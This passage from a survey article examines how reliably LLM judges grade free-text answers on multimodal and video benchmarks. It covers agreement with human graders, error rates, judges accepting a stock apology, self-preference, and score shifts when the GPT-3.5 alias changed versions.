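Shi and colleagues also tried a method with no judge, which takes the labelled option to which the tested model assigns the highest probability. This matched the human grades of the free-text answers 77.5% of the time on helpfulness and 70.9% on honesty, better than GPT-3.5 on both, but its 79.8% on harmlessness was worse than GPT-3.5's result. They suggest that GPT-3.5 applied unclear and inconsistent standards, and that it couldn't check answers against the image, which it wasn't given. The type of question probably matters too, because there are many ways to admit uncertainty or decline a request, and a single correct option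 gives the judge little help in recognizing them.

### Newer judges

Human checks published in 2026 report much higher agreement. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *MemEye*, test whether AI agents remember visual details from long conversations, and they use GPT-5.2 to grade free-text answers. It gives each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For the human check, they counted 0.5 and above as acceptance and compared these verdicts with those of one human annotator, who did not know which system had produced each answer. After they dropped one borderline case, 71 answers remained:

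| | Judge: accept | Judge: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: accept** | 40 | 1 |
| **Person: reject** | 1 | 29 |

The model's grades agreed with the human grades 97.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. Both disagreements came from one navigation question. Guo and colleagues give the full table, so readers can also calculate the two error rates, r = 1/41 (2.4%) and f = 1/30 (3.3%). Few of the other validations here make this possible.

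The sample of 71 is small and covers only 36 questions, each answered by two systems, so one awkward question can count twice, as it did here. Guo and colleagues also drew the same number of questions from each of their 12 categories, so half of the sampled questions required fine visual detail, compared with three quarters in the full benchmark. The published benchmark scores seem to average the judge's five-step ratings, but the check did not test whether a person would have given the same partial credit.

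Lee and colleagues ran two larger checks of their judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has downloadable weights and returns a yes-or-no verdict. The annotators, graduate students who had published AI research, saw the candidate answer, the reference answer and the judge's verdict, and decided whether the verdict was right.

In the first check, two annotators reviewed 600 randomly chosen verdicts. Kappa between the annotators and the judge was 0.61, and both annotators considered the judge wrong in 2.2% of cases. In the second check, two annotators reviewed all 300 verdicts from one run on the benchmark's test questions. Agreement was 95.8% and kappa was 0.91.

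Lee and colleagues also report that the annotators upheld 99.0% of the verdicts in the second check. This figure uses the same data but a more generous rule, counting a verdict as wrong only if both annotators objected. The published percentages imply that both objected to 3 verdicts, one objected to 19, and neither objected to the other 278. The judge's success rate is therefore 99.0% if a single objection is ignored, 95.8% if it counts as half an error, and 92.7% if it counts as a full error. All three figures are defensible, but a reader who sees only the 99.0% would get too favorable an impression of the judge.

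### Why the figures differ

| Study | Judge | Answers checked | What the human graders saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mañas and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | About 22,100, five graders each | Image, no reference answer | Correlation 0.69 |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 100, or 100 per ability | Not clearly stated | Over 90% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Over half of 1,002 questions, 12 models | Not clearly stated | 63–84% |
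| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 71, one grader | Reference answer | 97.2%, kappa 0.94 |
| Lee and colleagues, random sample | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 600, two graders | Reference answer and verdict | Kappa 0.61 |
| Lee and colleagues, full test set | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 300, two graders | Reference answer and verdict | 95.8%, kappa 0.91 |

Newer judges are probably better. On JudgeBench, where Norman and colleagues gave every judge the same text-only comparisons, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. But none of the multimodal studies in the table had an old and a new judge grade the same answers, so the increase from 69% to 97% can't all be credited to the judges.

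The human graders had different tasks. Crowd workers in the study by Mañas and colleagues decided whether an answer was true of the image, while annotators for Guo and colleagues and for Lee and colleagues decided whether it matched the reference answer. Matching is easier, but graders can miss faulty references this way. If the judge follows a wrong reference, the human grader marks its verdict as correct. The 2026 figures are good evidence that these judges compare two short texts about as well as a person does. The share of grades that are true to the video or image will be lower, by an amount that depends on how many references are wrong or incomplete.

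**Ambiguous questions.** When people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. Mañas and colleagues looked at ten answers on which their crowd workers disagreed. In most cases, either the minority or the majority could easily be right. Asked for the breed of a cat, a model answered "kitten", and two of five workers accepted it. Asked how many ceiling lights there were, a model answered "2", and three of five accepted it, since a third light was visible only as a reflection.

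For yes-or-no verdicts, human disagreement sets a simple ceiling. Where two people split, the judge matches exactly one of them, so its average agreement with the pair can't exceed

$$1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

where d is the share of answers on which the two people disagree. In the 300-verdict check by Lee and colleagues, the annotators disagreed on 6.3%, which puts the ceiling at 96.8%. The judge's 95.8% is almost as high as it could be. Without the human disagreement rate, a reader could not tell whether the missing 4% came from a poor judge or from questions with no clear answer.

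The mix of right and wrong answers may explain why Lee and colleagues found a kappa of 0.61 in a check of 600 verdicts and 0.91 in a check of 300, with the same judge and instructions. They report that right and wrong answers were balanced in the smaller check, but give neither the mix nor the raw percentage agreement for the larger one. If nine in ten of the 600 verdicts were "right", or nine in ten were "wrong", a kappa of 0.61 would correspond to about 93% agreement, close to the agreement in the smaller check. If the mix was even, it would correspond to about 80%, and the judge would have done much worse on the larger sample. Both annotators rejected only 2.2% of verdicts, which makes an uneven mix seem more likely.

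Lee and colleagues showed their annotators the judge's verdict and asked whether it was correct. People tend to go along with a proposed answer, especially in close cases, so this design probably raises agreement with the judge. It can also raise agreement between the two annotators, since both see the same verdict. That weakens the argument that the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Having the annotators grade the answers blind, and comparing afterward, would take little extra work. Guo and colleagues had their annotator grade independently, but they used only one, so they have no human disagreement rate to compare with.

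**Small samples.** A result of 90% agreement on 100 answers, like the one for Auto-Bench, has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.059$$

or about 6 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be 84% or 96%, which means the judge might misgrade one answer in six or one in twenty-five. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. By a formula that works better near 100% (the Wilson interval), the 97.2% that Guo and colleagues found on 71 answers is compatible with anything from about 90% to 99%, and the repeated questions make the real uncertainty somewhat larger.

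The error rates are harder to measure than overall agreement, because only wrong answers help to estimate f. Guo and colleagues had 30 wrong answers, so their estimate of 3.3% is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Measuring a false acceptance rate of around 10% to within 5 points takes about 140 wrong answers. If the tested model is right nine times out of ten, people would have to grade about 1,400 randomly chosen answers to find that many. Benchmark makers can save work by including answers from weaker models, provided those models make similar kinds of mistakes.

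## Which answers the judge misgrades

Judges make more mistakes on some kinds of answers than on others. This pattern favors whichever model writes more of the answers that the judge wrongly accepts, whereas random mistakes would affect all tested models roughly equally. In one case, a fixed sentence that answered none of the questions scored better than a real video model.

### The same apology for every question

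In *Beyond Raw Videos*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built EditVid-QA, a benchmark of 439 questions about edited short videos (visual effects, funny clips, memes and phone games). GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, often apologized instead of answering. To see how GPT-3.5 would grade such replies, the researchers submitted an apology as the answer to every question, such as "Sorry, I can't help with identifying or making assumptions about content in videos."

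The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted. LLaMA-VID is an open video model.

| Videos | GPT-3.5 judging: apology | LLaMA-VID | GPT-4V | GPT-4 judging: apology | LLaMA-VID | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 38.1 | 15.9 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 44.6 |
| Funny | 56.6 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 49.3 |
| Memes | 57.3 | 21.6 | 89.1 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 80.6 |
| Games | 64.0 | 36.0 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 61.8 |

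With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the apology scored higher than LLaMA-VID in every category. Since the apology is always wrong, the first column is the judge's false acceptance rate for that answer.

The apology scored even higher on the Video-ChatGPT benchmark, which rates answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities. GPT-3.5 gave it 4.4 for correctness, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4V's answers and 2.8 for LLaMA-VID's, and 4.7 for understanding the order of events. GPT-4 gave it 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. GPT-3.5 may have scored it highly partly because an apology contradicts nothing in the reference answer, but the experiment doesn't test that.

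Xu and colleagues switched to GPT-4 as the judge and added a filter that removes answers containing "sorry" or "apologize". Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the filter lowered GPT-4V's correctness rating from 3.6 to 3.0 and its rating for the order of events from 3.4 to 2.1, while LLaMA-VID's ratings stayed the same. A good part of GPT-4V's unfiltered score had evidently come from apologies.

Both remedies have gaps. The filter would miss a refusal worded as "I am unable to determine this" and might catch a correct answer such as "he apologizes to his friend." GPT-4 also gave the apology 2.12 for consistency, close to LLaMA-VID's 2.3. That may be due more to how consistency is defined than to the judge, because the rating compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, and a model that apologizes both times is consistent. Xu and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4 agreed with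 human graders, so the 0% acceptance rate is good evidence only about apologies.

### Wrong answers that judges accept

Judges often accept an answer that is on topic but doesn't answer the question, such as "sink" when the question asks what kind of sink it is. Mañas and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 accepted "refrigerator" as the answer to "What does this device generally do?" Similar errors occur with yes/no questions. Asked "Is the floor made of wood?", a model answered "tile", which a judge may accept as plausible but the human graders marked wrong. This case is debatable, since most people would understand "tile" to mean no. Mañas and colleagues added a warning in capital letters that only "yes" or "no" could be correct, but it helped GPT-3.5 only slightly.

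Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could also favor answers that deny an object is present. This could reward weak video models, which may give such answers because they failed to detect the object. The researchers illustrate the problem with an example but don't measure how often it happens.

GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer judge, made mistakes like the one about the sink. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) gave models an image with a caption for a different scene and asked them to report the content of one or the other. GPT-5.4-mini decided whether each answer was based on the image, the caption or neither, and human graders checked 100 of these decisions.

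| | Judge: image or caption | Judge: neither |
|---|---|---|
| **People: image or caption** | 87 | 0 |
| **People: neither** | 11 | 2 |

If "neither" counts as a rejection, the judge rejected no acceptable answers but accepted 11 of the 13 bad ones. Hua and colleagues report that some of these were very short answers from older models, related to the topic but saying little. Overall agreement was still 88%, because most of the answers were acceptable. (One of the 87 was a caption answer that the judge attributed to the image.)

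With only 13 bad answers, the underlying false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 96%. The judging prompt may also have raised the rate. Asking which source the answer was "primarily grounded in" could encourage a judge to choose one of the two sources. An ordinary yes-or-no prompt might give a lower rate.

The most detailed list of grading mistakes comes from text-only work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, collected more than 1.3 million replies from 53 language models. Human annotators labelled about 5,000 of the replies on which automatic judges had disagreed, and explained their decisions. Liu and colleagues sorted the explanations into more than 30 error patterns. Wrong answers that can mislead a judge include:

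- the right option letter followed by the text of an unrelated option
- one answer when the question asks for several
- a long sequence with a few wrong elements
- an equivalent formula that isn't fully simplified, when the question asks for the simplest form
- a right answer that the model abandons later in its reply

### Right answers that judges reject

Extra detail is a common reason for rejecting a right answer. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes lowered an answer's grade for giving more detail than the reference, even when the detail was at least partly correct. GPT-4 tended to give such answers high scores based on its background knowledge. This is probably an improvement, though it may lead GPT-4 to accept invented details.

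Differences in form cause other false rejections. In the text-only work by Liu and colleagues, the troublesome cases include answers in different units, decreases written as negative numbers, and equivalent formulas that look different. Judges can also wrongly reject a reply that corrects an initial mistake, or one that gives only one of several acceptable answers listed in the reference.

Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, describe false rejections by a judge that could see the image. They trained models to ask the user for missing information when a picture alone doesn't settle a question. GPT-4o graded the final answers, and its verdicts matched human grades about 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter:

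- It rejected "1010" as a time on a 24-hour clock because the colon was missing.
- In a question from a user reporting to a leader, it rejected the answer that the leader was the person on the left, because the image contained no explicit proof.
- It rejected "the stock is performing well", which people had accepted because the text in the image was green, and demanded more information about the market.

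GPT-4o was much stricter than people on ClearVQA, one of the test sets. It accepted between 1.5% and 8.3% of the answers from three small models without special training, while people accepted between 23% and 28% in a sample.

The judge may have required more evidence partly because it had less information. The human graders saw any clarifying question and the user's reply along with the final answer. Cao and colleagues' published judging prompt includes only the image, the original question and the final answer. It has no reference answer, although they describe the grading as a comparison with the labelled answers. If the user's reply supplied a missing fact, a judge using that prompt would not have received it. Adding the exchange to the prompt might remove some of these errors without changing the judge.

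### Numbers, lists and other types of answer

Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench, a test of how well judges grade against reference answers, from 2,817 of their labelled replies. The questions are text-only and come mostly from mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks. The table shows how often three general-purpose models gave the right verdict when they did not write out their reasoning first.

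| Type of answer | Items | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 89.4% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Sequence | 468 | 88.3% | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| Short text | 354 | 83.1% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| Yes/no | 46 | 80.4% | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| Formula | 343 | 68.6% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Several sub-questions | 281 | 68.3% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Number | 434 | 64.1% | 63.6% | 68.2% |

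These figures are much lower than a judge would achieve on an ordinary benchmark, because Liu and colleagues removed the replies that were easy to grade. The differences between rows are more useful but can also mislead. For example, judges score 85% or more on sequences mainly because most sequences in the test are wrong. A program that rejected every sequence would score at least 84%.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were worst at grading numbers, but another text-only study found the opposite pattern. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on questions about a written passage, where the reference is usually a short phrase. The judges did especially well on numbers and dates and worst on answers such as job titles. The two findings are compatible because a number copied from a passage is easy to compare with the reference, while the judge has to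 find the result of a long calculation in the reply and may then need to round it or convert its units. Ho and colleagues note that a judge may need the passage to settle ambiguous cases involving job titles.

The closest multimodal evidence comes from Mañas and colleagues, who sorted by hand 400 answers that exact matching had rejected. GPT-3.5 was good at recognizing synonyms and wordy answers. It had more difficulty with vague questions and questions with several valid answers, where the older Flan-T5 generally did better. Judges therefore seem least reliable on the most common category of mismatch in that sample.

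### Whether newer judges are too lenient or too strict

People who labelled disputed replies for VerifierBench found most of them wrong, and Liu and colleagues suggest that judges may tend to accept too many answers. This is fairly weak evidence because the tested models got many of the questions wrong, so most disputed replies could be wrong even if the judges had no such tendency.

Their results for the finished test point the other way. Besides accuracy, Liu and colleagues report F1, a score based on how well a judge identifies the right answers:

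$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{F_1\, e}{2(1 - F_1)}$$

Here a is the share of all items that were right answers and that the judge accepted, and e is the share that it misgraded. On numbers, GPT-4.1 misgraded 35.9% of the items and had an F1 of 0.316, so a = 8.3%, or 36 of the 434 items. The same calculation for all seven types gives about 660 accepted right answers out of 1,092 in the test, so GPT-4.1 rejected about 40% of the right answers. In its remaining errors, it accepted about 140 of the 1,725 wrong or unusable items.

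| Judge | Right answers rejected (r) | Wrong or unusable answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 40% | about 8% |
| GPT-4o | about 50% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 33% | about 16% |

All three judges were too strict on these difficult items, whereas GPT-5.4-mini, which Hua and colleagues used, was too lenient with vague descriptions of pictures. The type of answer may explain the difference. A vague answer on the right topic looks acceptable at a glance, but recognizing that two formulas are equivalent takes some work, and the three judges had to give their verdicts immediately.

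The instructions given to a judge also affect which errors it makes. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found in text-only tests that asking one small judge to be lenient led it to accept wrong answers, while asking another to be strict led it to reject right ones. Newer judges may no longer err mainly by accepting wrong answers. Guo and colleagues' human check of GPT-5.2 found one wrong answer accepted and one right answer rejected.

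### Errors that come from the reference answer

A better judge would not fix errors caused by faulty references, so researchers who want to measure the judge alone need to remove or label those references.

Ho and colleagues sampled 200 questions for their human check and dropped 39 because the reference answer was incorrect. On the remaining 161, the verdicts of their best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a correlation of 0.85 with human grades. That is a fair measure of the judge, but it overstates how reliable the scores would be on the original datasets, which still contain questions with incorrect reference answers.

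VerifierBench keeps faulty items and labels them "invalid", along with replies that are cut off, garbled or endlessly repetitive. Invalid items make up 7% of the test, but the label doesn't separate bad references from bad replies, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. General-purpose judges had trouble recognizing invalid items. GPT-4.1's average accuracy across four subject areas fell from 81.1% when it could mark them incorrect to 74.4% when it had to identify them as invalid.

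When a question has several reference answers, the rare ones are more likely to be mistakes. Mañas and colleagues dropped any reference answer that occurred less than a quarter as often as the most common one. On one set of answers from BLIP-2, this raised the correlation between Flan-T5's grades and human grades from 0.63 to 0.68, so some of the judge's apparent errors came from the references.

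People can tell the judge's errors from errors in the reference by grading each disputed answer twice, first against the reference and then against the image or video. If the judge's verdict conflicts with the first grade, the judge made a mistake. If it agrees with the first grade but conflicts with the second, the reference is wrong. This takes more work than the usual check only for the disputed answers.

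### Whether judges favor their own model family

Benchmark makers often use a judge from the same company as one of the tested models. This is a serious problem if judges favor answers from their own family, and there is good evidence that they do when ranking answers by quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The effect was largest for the two GPT judges, although their answers placed only second and fourth overall.

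A judge may rank its own answers highly because they are better, so a high rank alone doesn't prove favoritism. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores with scores from three other models, which it uses as a proxy for the answers' true quality. It also finds that answer style and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training affect how strongly the judge favors its own answers.

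Grading against a reference gives a judge less room to apply its own preferences. In the only direct test of favoritism in this setting, Ho and colleagues had Qwen and Llama models grade answers from themselves and from related models, and found no preference for a judge's own answers or those of its model family.

Their published scores allow a simple check of the family result. On two of their datasets, Quoref and DROP, Llama 3.3 was a more lenient judge than Qwen 2.5, scoring answers from Llama 3.1 models about 3 points higher and answers from Qwen 2 models about 4 points higher. If judges favored their own families, the gap should have been larger for the Llama answers.

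This is reassuring for short answers with clear references. The study covered only text and used judges from 2024 or earlier, and its findings may not apply to long video descriptions, where the judge has to decide which details matter. Benchmark makers can test for the problem by grading the same answers with judges from two families and checking whether the gap between their scores depends on which model wrote the answers.

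## How the choice and version of the judge change the score

A benchmark score depends on the judge as well as on the model being tested, and developers can change the judge without meaning to. This happened to researchers who graded video models with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and early 2024, because the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" referred to different releases at different times.

### One name, several judges

Wu (2024), in *FreeVA*, measured how the judge affects the score. FreeVA is a simple way to use an image model on video without any training on video. It encodes a few frames, usually four, one at a time with the image model LLaVA-1.5, then passes the results together to the model's language part. Wu used it to test whether models trained on video did any better, and graded the answers with the Video-ChatGPT procedure.

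The script for that procedure requests "gpt-3.5-turbo", an alias that OpenAI could point to a newer release. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Will gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 be unusable soon after 0125 launch?*, quotes the company's notice of one such change. OpenAI would automatically move users of the alias to the January 2024 version two weeks after its launch. Anyone who requested the June 2023 version by its full name could keep using it for a while.

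The table shows the accuracy that each version gave to FreeVA with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Judge version | Default for "gpt-3.5-turbo" | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (0301) | Until June 2023 | 82.4 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| June 2023 (0613) | June 2023 to February 2024 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| November 2023 (1106) | Never | 74.4 | Not reported | 54.4 |
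| January 2024 (0125) | From February 2024 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 51.6 |

Accuracy fell by 10.6, 14.4 and 4.6 points between the March and June versions. By comparison, using the 13-billion-parameter model instead of the 7-billion one never added more than 1.1 points under any of the three default versions.

No fixed correction would convert scores from one version to another, because the January version was more generous than the June version on MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA but stricter on ActivityNet-QA. On ActivityNet-QA, the January version gave a lower accuracy but a higher average score on the 0 to 5 scale (3.54, compared with 3.46 for June). Wu had no human grades for these answers, so we can't tell from the experiment which version was closest to the truth.

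Comparisons that use a single version of the judge avoid this problem. When the June version judged all the answers, an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.6 on MSVD-QA. After training on Video-ChatGPT's data, it scored 69.0 or 57.1, depending on how much of the model Wu retrained. The 0.6-point drop is too small to mean much, but the 12.5-point drop supports Wu's argument that this training data did not help.

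### Scores from different versions in one table

Researchers usually copy their rivals' scores from earlier papers, so their comparison tables mix judge versions. Wu's own table tries to make this visible by labelling each system with the version that probably graded it. These are some of the systems with 7-billion-parameter language models:

| System | Judge version | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
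|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | March (guess) | 64.9 | 49.3 | 35.2 |
| VaQuitA | March (stated) | 74.6 | 68.6 | 48.8 |
| Video-LLaVA | June (guess) | 70.7 | 59.2 | 45.3 |
| MovieChat | January (guess) | 75.2 | 52.7 | 45.7 |
| FreeVA | March | 81.5 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| FreeVA | June | 71.2 | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| FreeVA | January | 73.8 | 60.0 | 51.2 |

Under the June version of the judge, FreeVA and Video-LLaVA score nearly the same on MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA. If Wu had reported only the March results, FreeVA would have appeared to lead by 10.8 points on MSVD-QA and 13.7 on MSRVTT-QA.

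VaQuitA's reported scores are higher than Video-LLaVA's on all three datasets, but they would be lower on all three if they fell as much as FreeVA's did between the March and June versions of the judge. This adjustment is rough because a change of judge may not affect every model equally. VaQuitA's paper dates from December 2023, when the alias already pointed to the June version, so its developers must have either requested the March version, which gives higher scores, by name or graded their answers months earlier.

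Most of the version labels are guesses based on when each paper appeared, and some are doubtful. Wu assigns MovieChat to the January 2024 version but cites the paper as a 2023 work, so the label can be right only if MovieChat's developers regraded the answers for a later revision. Wu also assigns FrozenBiLM to the March version, although its figures probably came from a different grader.

### Why short answers may be more exposed

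The judge's version made almost no difference on Video-ChatGPT's text-generation benchmark, where the judge rates longer answers on five qualities. FreeVA's ratings under the March, June and January versions differed by at most 0.02 points on each quality.

Wu doesn't explain the contrast, but short reference answers may be part of the reason. Fang, Mao and colleagues (2024) report in *MMBench-Video* that reference answers in MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA are always one word long, and those in ActivityNet-QA average 1.3 words. Many of the questions ask "who", and the reference is a general term such as "man" or "someone". If a model answers "a chef" and the reference is "man", the judge has little information to compare, and a slight change in strictness can turn a yes into a no. With a longer reference, a similar change might move a rating by one point or not at all.

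Answer length can't fully explain why changing the judge's version shifts some scores more than others. MMBench-Video's reference answers average 8.4 words, yet switching from the June to the November version of GPT-3.5 raised Video-LLaVA's average score from 1.80 to 2.09 on a scale of 0 to 3, or by about 10% of the scale. The same switch moved FreeVA's average score on MSVD-QA by only 3% of its scale. The grading instructions may matter as much as answer length.

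A stable rating can still be inaccurate. On the same text-generation benchmark, GPT-3.5 gave a stock apology 4.4 out of 5 for correctness.

### Naming the version

Wu urged researchers to state which version of GPT-3.5 they used. *SlowFast-LLaVA* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites Wu's finding and names the January 2024 version as the judge for its own video model, but its main comparison lists other papers' scores without versions. On MSVD-QA, its 7-billion-parameter model leads the previous best training-free method by 0.3 points (79.1 against 78.8). Scores from the June and January versions differed by 2.6 points on the same dataset, so a lead that small means little unless the same version graded both models.

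Naming the judge's version makes a score easier to interpret, but others can reproduce the score only while that version is available. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives shutdown dates of September 13, 2024 for the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, September 28, 2026 for the November version, and October 23, 2026 for the January version and the alias itself. Researchers can no longer regrade an old model's answers with the judge that first graded them, and the Video-ChatGPT script needs a new judge to run.

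Newer judges are being retired too. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to follow on January 14, 2027, a date OpenAI announced only three months ahead. A benchmark such as MMOU, which uses GPT-5 as its judge, will then need a new one. If its developers have saved the tested models' answers, the new judge can grade old and new answers alike, which keeps the results comparable. If they saved only the scores, they would have to run every model again, and some of those models may no longer be available.

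### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Fang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the judge because of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. Their benchmark, MMBench-Video, has 1,998 questions about YouTube videos, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 (entirely incorrect) to 3 (entirely correct). To test their choice of judge, they graded two models with five judges. Two of the researchers also rated the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions, and the last two columns give each judge's average distance from those ratings.

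| Judge | Video-LLaVA's score | GPT-4o's score | Error on Video-LLaVA | Error on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 1.80 | 2.11 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

GPT-3.5 scored answers far too generously, and its newer version was further from the human ratings than the older one. This generosity also hid much of the difference between the tested models. GPT-4o scored 17% higher than Video-LLaVA with either version of GPT-3.5 as the judge, but 54% or 79% higher with GPT-4 Turbo, depending on the version.

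The difference between 54% and 79% shows that the judge's version still mattered with the better judge. The newer GPT-4 Turbo lowered Video-LLaVA's score by 0.15 but GPT-4o's by only 0.01. Both versions were about equally close to the human ratings, and 100 questions are too few to show which measured the gap between the models more accurately.

Qwen2-72B, whose weights anyone could download, matched the human ratings almost as closely as GPT-4 Turbo did. Fang and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the official judge and left downloadable judges for further study. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so Qwen2-72B would have been easier to keep using.

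### Judges that stay the same

Downloading a judge's weights prevents silent updates. No company can change or withdraw the downloaded file, and other researchers can run exactly the same model. Repeated runs may still give slightly different verdicts, even with the most deterministic settings. Several benchmarks discussed earlier use judges with downloadable weights, including C3PO and the long-video benchmark by Lee and colleagues.

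A small judge can be enough when the answers are simple. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) compares many versions of its image models on seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, with about 6,300 questions in total. The judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, extracts the answer from a free-form reply and compares it with the reference. It needs 9 GB of memory, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and grades all 6,300 answers in about a minute.

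When Kancheti and colleagues regraded all the answers with GPT-5, it agreed with their small judge with a kappa of 0.997. The tested models got about two thirds of the questions right, so the judges gave different verdicts on roughly nine of 6,300 answers. However, most of the answers were short or multiple choice, and the judge mainly had to recognize that "a car" matches "car" or that "Y" means "Yes". The check also didn't compare the small judge with people, so it would not reveal mistakes that both models make. The result is good evidence that such benchmarks don't require paying for a large judge, but not that a small judge can grade long descriptions of a video.

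On harder material, the judge's size can affect how strict it is. *CLBench-V* (2026), a benchmark that tests how multimodal models learn from material supplied with a question, compares several judges on the same two sets of answers. Qwen3-VL-4B gave the highest average score, and Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family, gave the lowest. The smaller model may accept more wrong answers, or the larger one may reject more right ones. Human grades of the same answers would be needed to tell which.

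Benchmark makers can show how much their results depend on the judge by publishing scores from several judges. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests multimodal models as assistants, gives detailed scores for four models, with GPT-5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have downloadable weights, so other researchers will still be able to compare new models with these four after GPT-5 is no longer available.

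### Judges trained to grade

Another option is a small model trained specifically to compare answers with references. *xVerify* (2025) introduced a family of such judges in several sizes, trained on language models' long replies to difficult questions, which GPT-4o and human annotators had labelled. In the paper's own tests, the smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, beat every other method except GPT-4o, and the larger ones beat GPT-4o as well.

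Liu and colleagues, who built the VerifierBench test, also trained a family of judges called CompassVerifier. Their training data included labelled replies, equivalent versions of the same formula, examples based on common grading mistakes, and many rewordings of the judging prompt. The table shows average results across the four subject areas of VerifierBench.

| Judge | Trained to grade | Accuracy | F1 |
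|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | Yes | 90.8% | 87.7 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | Yes | 85.0% | 80.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 81.1% | 69.8 |
| xVerify-8B | Yes | 80.8% | 70.4 |
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 79.8% | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 79.1% | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 76.4% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 73.3% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 71.0% | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 59.1% | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 57.9% | 42.1 |

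In these comparisons, a judge's training seems to matter more than its size. The smallest xVerify model graded more accurately than GPT-4o, which had helped label xVerify's training data, and an xVerify model sixteen times larger scored only one point higher than the smallest. Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate than the far larger Qwen3-235B, although it had a lower F1.

Some of these gaps exaggerate the benefits of training. Liu and colleagues built the test by discarding replies on which three Qwen2.5 models (7B, 14B and 32B) gave the same verdict. If three judges disagree about an answer, at most two of them can be right, so their average accuracy on such items can't exceed about 67%. The low scores of the Qwen2.5 models are partly a result of how Liu and colleagues selected the items. CompassVerifier, by contrast, had an advantage because its training data came from the same pool of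 replies as the test, although no item appeared in both.

VerifyBench, which another team built, gives a fairer comparison. On its hard part, CompassVerifier-32B reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for xVerify-8B and 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3. CompassVerifier-32B led DeepSeek-V3 by about eight points on this test and by almost twelve on VerifierBench.

Specially trained judges can also fail when the prompt changes. When Liu and colleagues switched to VerifyBench's own judging prompt, xVerify stopped following the instructions and produced no usable results. CompassVerifier stayed above 86%, probably because its training included many different prompts.

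All of these tests use text-only questions, and Liu and colleagues left out open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear margin of error. Trained judges look promising for multimodal benchmarks with short, definite answers, because the judge usually gets only text on these benchmarks too. The tests give little evidence about how trained judges handle vague descriptions of images, which GPT-5.4-mini misjudged in the study by Hua and colleagues.

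### What a newer or larger judge improves

Benchmark makers often assume that a newer or larger judge will be more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four releases of MiniMax-M2, from M2 to M2.7. Some of the tests also included GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for comparison.

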